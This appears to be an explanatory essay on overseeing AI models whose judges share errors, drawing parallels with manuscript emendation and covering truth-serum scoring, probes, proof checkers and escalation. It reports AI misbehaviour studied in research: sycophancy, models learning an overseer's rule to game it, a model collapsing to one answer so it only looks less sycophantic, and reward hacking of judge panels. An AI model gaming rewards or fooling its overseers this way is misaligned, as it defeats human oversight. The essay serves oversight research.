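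*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) pools answers from several models. This can expose an error that one model keeps repeating, but not one that all the models share. Models may agree even when a question has no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with scores of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

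On multiple-choice tests, unrelated mistakes can land on the same option, but the reasoning behind them may still differ. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) collected 128 responses to each question and compared the reasoning behind them. Their method can overturn a majority whose reasoning varies widely if a minority's reasoning is more consistent. It was 1.5 points more accurate than a majority vote.

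Editors could sometimes use differing readings to guess the lost word behind them, because the scribes had that word, or some corruption of it, in front of them. An AI model may never have seen the right answer. The hardest written question in Manrique and colleagues' test asked which judge wrote a particular 2025 court ruling. If a model was trained before the ruling, its wrong guesses wouldn't help an overseer work out the judge's name.

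### When models learn the rule

Unlike a medieval scribe, a model trained on an overseer's verdicts can learn what the overseer prefers. In the example of famous and obscure options, suppose models learn to give the obscure answer on 30% of the questions where the famous one is right, up from 5%. Splits then become almost as common when the famous option is right as when the obscure one is. If the famous option is right on 70% of the questions, an overseer who sides with the obscure answer after a split will be wrong about twice as often as right.

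Respondents can manipulate the surprisingly popular rule by lying about their predictions. In the Philadelphia example, people who want "yes" to win could vote yes but predict that nobody else will. If just over a quarter of the yes voters did this, the average predicted yes vote would fall below the actual 67%, and "yes", the wrong answer, would win.

To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, people who voted "no" would score about 0.62 for their answer, and people who voted "yes" about −0.19. In theory, answering honestly is the best strategy in a large group if everyone else is honest too.

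Mytsyk and colleagues used this system to train language models without telling them the correct answers. A model gave 64 responses to each question, each with an answer and a prediction, and the training reinforced the highest-scoring responses. After training, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer to suit the user on 4% of questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy when it saw the user's opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Its accuracy without the user's opinion fell by only two points, so it hadn't become generally contrarian. But three of the four other models they trained changed little on the same test.

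The training could also fail while appearing to succeed. When the researchers stopped rewarding accurate predictions, SmolLM3-3B began giving the same answer to every question. On one version of the test, this made it seem much less sycophantic, because it never changed its answer to agree with the user.

Even the full scoring system can't distinguish the truth from its opposite. If the model reversed its honest answer in every response and adjusted its predictions to match, the scores would be the same. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model being mostly honest to begin with. The system also can't correct a unanimous error. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all 64 responses and predicts in each that the others will agree, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing.

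A related system that gives a larger reward for agreeing on a rare answer reduced sycophancy about as much, while two others without that bonus had no significant effect. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the rarity bonus caused the reduction. If they are right, the bonus that makes the reward useful is also one that a model might exploit by giving unusual answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a method that scores an answer by how much it helps another model predict what the remaining participants will say, rather than by how rare it is. If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives them higher scores. In one experiment, the method restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through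 malicious training, even though the scoring model was about sixty times smaller.

An unusual answer scores nothing under this system unless it helps predict the others. But if most participants share a misconception, a model's answer will help predict theirs if it repeats the misconception, and may not if it corrects it.

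## What can be done about an error that every source shares?

Comparing manuscripts can't expose an error that they all inherited from their archetype, such as *famam* for *Fabam* in Seneca's satire on Claudius. An overseer whose AI judges all share an error is in the same position, and needs evidence that doesn't come from the judges.

### Two truths behind the same scores

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges that give numerical scores. It treats each score as the true quality of an answer plus the judge's error. If the answer's true quality were two points lower and every judge overrated it by two points more, the scores would be the same.

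Suppose three judges score two answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three judges | 7, 8, 6 | 5, 6, 4 |
| First possibility: true quality | 7 | 5 |
| First possibility: judges' errors | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +1, −1 |
| Second possibility: true quality | 5 | 7 |
| Second possibility: judges' errors | +2, +3, +1 | −2, −1, −3 |

In the first case Answer 1 is better, and the judges differ only because one is a little generous and another a little strict. In the second case Answer 2 is better, but all three judges have a bias towards Answer 1, perhaps because it is longer. No calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases, and adding more judges with the same bias wouldn't help. Considering the first case more likely because it needs smaller errors relies on an assumption about the judges that we can't confirm from the scores.

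Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines AI models that simulate human users, and attributes 58% of the variance in their errors to a component that all the models share. Subtracting the same correction from every model's estimates made them more accurate but left the disagreement between models unchanged. Calculating that correction required real answers from some of the countries in the study.

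Averaging can even make a shared bias look more trustworthy. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts the random noise to 29% of one evaluator's but barely reduces the bias, doing only as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

A shared error does more harm when a developer uses the panel to pick the best of many answers, because the search tends to find answers that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on the expected overrating. The part of that limit due to the judges' errors grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidate answers, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by 73%.

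The same problem arises when judges only choose the better of two answers. If long answers usually win, they may be better, or the judges may like length. A common correction is to estimate the preference for length statistically and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the comparisons contain no information about how to divide the effect between quality and bias. Every division fitted equally well in 48 sets of real verdicts, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. The common correction works only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. On two benchmarks where longer answers did tend to be better, it made the rankings worse.

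### What contradictions can prove

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for false agreement, the rate at which two overseers accept the same false claim when each can only accept or reject it.

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of false claims that each overseer accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If one overseer accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent and about 2.5% when r is 0.3. The overlap can be at most 5%, which happens when the first overseer accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

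The formula requires knowing which claims are false, but pairs of opposite claims can reveal some shared errors without that knowledge. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten.

| What both models do | Pairs | What the verdicts show |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both claims | 6 | A certain shared error |
| Accept only the false claim | 4 | Consistent agreement |
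| Accept only the true claim | 70 | Consistent agreement |
| Have no accepted claim in common | 20 | No false agreement |

The overseer sees six contradictions and 74 consistent agreements. Any of the 74 could be wrong, so the overseer can conclude only that between 6 and 80 agreements are false. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow this range without assuming something about which claims are true. This is Afrin and Shihab's limit again, since swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair changes nothing the overseer can see.

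Even the lower limit depends on exactly one claim in each pair being true. If a badly written pair contains two true claims, models that accept both will seem to share an error even though they are right. The pairs in the study came from benchmarks with known structure, but in practice an overseer would have to write the opposite claims or have a model write them.

### Fifteen models and their internal signals

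A model's internal activity might reveal a mistake that isn't apparent from its answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families, using five datasets. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, and compared pairs of probes with pairs of ordinary text answers.

At first the text answers had 30.2% false agreement, partly because the models answered "yes" far too often. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the threshold so that text answers and probes accepted the same share of claims.

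| Share of false claims | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Probes produced less false agreement than text answers, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the text answers (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison also gives the probes some advantage, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but used the text answers without adjustment.

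The contradiction check caught 30 to 78% of false agreements in the adjusted text answers, depending on the dataset, and 5 to 77% in the probes. It did worst on yes-or-no reading questions. For one type of probe, 73% of the false agreements on these questions were cases where both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their text answers were false, but the check could prove only 2 to 11% false.

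Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. The pair with the least correlated errors could be a poor choice. On short factual statements, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were also less accurate.

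The researchers also trained detectors to pick out false claims that both probes had accepted. On familiar data, the better detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, detectors scored only 64 to 66% on average, and some did worse than guessing. A simpler method ranks claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. It scored 71% or 77%, depending on the type of probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

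These results don't contradict the proof that verdicts alone can't reveal a shared error, because the detectors also use the models' internal activity. The probes could interpret that activity only after someone supplied labels. All the claims came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

### Evidence that doesn't share the error

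Emendation works when the editor knows something that didn't come from the manuscripts. Overseers can look for similar evidence in labelled samples, executed code, proofs, experiments and expert review. This evidence helps only if it doesn't contain the error they are looking for.

Reference answers sometimes come from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 folders of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the other 39. For most folders, the test therefore measured agreement with another model, as the paper acknowledges.

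*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examines reference answers that have the same bias as the judges. If the bias affects all of them equally, the calculation counts it as quality, with no sign of error. A less uniform bias can be estimated from two sets of references, but only under strict assumptions. Both real panels tried, one of human raters and one of AI models from six providers, failed a preliminary test of those assumptions.

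A single stronger judge isn't a good enough reference either. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the reference look exactly like an error shared by all the judges being tested. They recommend using two references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model. When they compared two AI references from different families, the scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an overseer's conclusions would depend on which reference they chose.

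### What labelled samples can settle

A random sample checked by reliable people can measure how often a panel's approvals are wrong, but it is less useful for ruling out rare errors. If experts check 100 approvals and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without a mistake. Even then, the sample wouldn't show which of the unchecked approvals are wrong.

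Labels can also show how to correct a bias. Xu and colleagues used at least ten trusted labels to decide whether to correct for length, and they never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, though they estimate the rate could be as high as 6%. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulates panels of 20 judges that share a bias and uses 100 or 400 human labels to interpret their verdicts. This worked even when the judges' preferences were the opposite of people's, because the method could learn to reverse them. It did noticeably worse when the judges were near-copies of one another and measured something largely unrelated to human preferences.

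In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) asked how many labels a judge model can save when it evaluates a model at least as good as itself. They first show how badly such a judge can do without labels. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is the better model.

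A small set of correct labels can fix an error that every source shares. The overseer has the judge score a large number of answers, uses the labelled ones to estimate the judge's average error, and subtracts that error. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but its precision depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones.

most that the labels can be multiplied by = 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

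Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, the squared correlation can't exceed one half. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, 1,000 labels are therefore worth at most 2,000. The gain is often smaller. If a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge correctly marks 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, 1,000 labels are worth about 1,640.

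In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot conversations, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts exceeded the factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the limit still held when the models being judged were as good as the judge.

The theorem concerns estimates of a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how well a judge can find individual mistakes. It also doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

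### Code, proofs and experiments

Running a program can reveal an error even if every judge approved it, because the program may crash or return the wrong output. But passing tests shows only that the program works on the cases tested. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times. Tests can also be too hard to show which of a model's answers are better. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a small model failed every set of programming tests.

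A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can catch a mistake that every model reading the argument might miss. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. If OpenAI had formalised the argument containing the sign error that led it to withdraw three manuscripts, a checker should have rejected the faulty step.

The checker doesn't confirm that somebody formalised the right statement. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. Lean therefore accepts a proof that *a* − *b* is never below zero. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the symbols in their ordinary sense would believe something false. If an AI model translates a problem into Lean and other models check the translation, they could all miss this kind of mistake. A person still has to read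 the theorem and its definitions, though this usually takes much less work than reading the proof.

Experiments can expose shared errors about the physical world, where code and proofs can't settle most claims. If every model gives the same wrong melting point for a compound, heating a sample will reveal the error, as long as the sample is pure and the thermometer works. The result doesn't depend on what the models learned from text, so it can test their answer much as ancient papyri tested editors' conjectures. But an experiment shows only what happened under the conditions tested, and researchers who ask the same models to interpret the result may reintroduce the shared error.

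Overseers can also experiment on the judges. Xu and colleagues wrote the same content in a short and an elaborated version, so that any consistent preference had to come from the presentation. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version every time. Including such pairs among the comparisons let the researchers separate the judges' preference from the quality of the answers, which they couldn't have done by adding more of the ordinary comparisons. But someone has to suspect a particular bias before designing an experiment to find it.

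### What expert reviewers can settle

People can expose biases that AI judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges and people rated the same samples of models' behaviour. The AI judges' ratings tended to match how the models described themselves, but the human ratings did not. Adding more AI judges would only have made the match look more convincing. The AI judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was also correlated much more strongly with its length (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44).

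Expert reviewers have biases too, and some may be the same as the models'. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on medical AI, warns that even experts' choices between answers can depend on fluency, formatting or a confident tone instead of clinical safety. It recommends that experts rate each clinical criterion separately as well as giving an overall preference, so that an overseer can see when the ratings and the preference conflict. Experts should also give their verdict before seeing the AI's, since the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions often accepted them.

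Expert review is most useful when the expert can consult something the models didn't use, such as a patient's records or the original court ruling. An expert who only rereads the AI's answer may have little more evidence than another judge model would.

### When to leave a question open

Editors who can't repair a passage mark it with an obelus. An overseer can similarly decline to give a verdict and escalate the case to somebody with better evidence, but the hard part is knowing when to do this.

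Disagreement, contradictions and low confidence are all reasons to escalate a verdict to a person. Trust or Escalate, a system Kohli mentions, uses a single judge's confidence to decide when to do this. But none of these signals reveals an error that all the judges make confidently and consistently. An overseer who escalated only disagreements would have accepted about 29 wrong verdicts among the 319 on which Kohli's nine judges were unanimous.

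Checking the claims that sources agree on least confidently can find some of these errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, about 10% of the claims that both probes accepted were false. Among the tenth that they accepted least confidently, 23% were false. With 1,000 accepted claims, checking those 100 would find about 23 false ones and miss about 79. Checking 100 at random would find only about ten, but it would give an unbiased estimate of how many remain, so an overseer should do some of both.

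Overseers can then use the estimated error rate to help decide what to escalate. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as having to review an answer, and reviewers catch the mistakes, review is worthwhile wherever more than 1% of approvals are wrong. By that standard, even the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study would need review.

An overseer should escalate some questions no matter how confidently the judges agree, such as questions about events after the judges' training and questions where every judge relied on the same summary of the evidence. The overseer can identify these in advance from what the judges had access to.

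Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's abstentions can distort comparisons between models if it abstains more often on questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models get every easy question right, but one gets 80% of the hard questions right and the other 40%. Their true scores are 90% and 70%, but a judge that abstains on all the hard questions would score both at 100%. The overseer has to get the skipped questions reviewed, or at least report how many there were and of what kind.

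When no outside evidence is available, the overseer should record the answer as unverified. Maas's warning about unmarked corruptions applies here too. AI adds a further danger, because developers may train new models on verdicts the overseer has accepted. An unmarked error could then pass to all of those models, and their agreement would look like new evidence for it.
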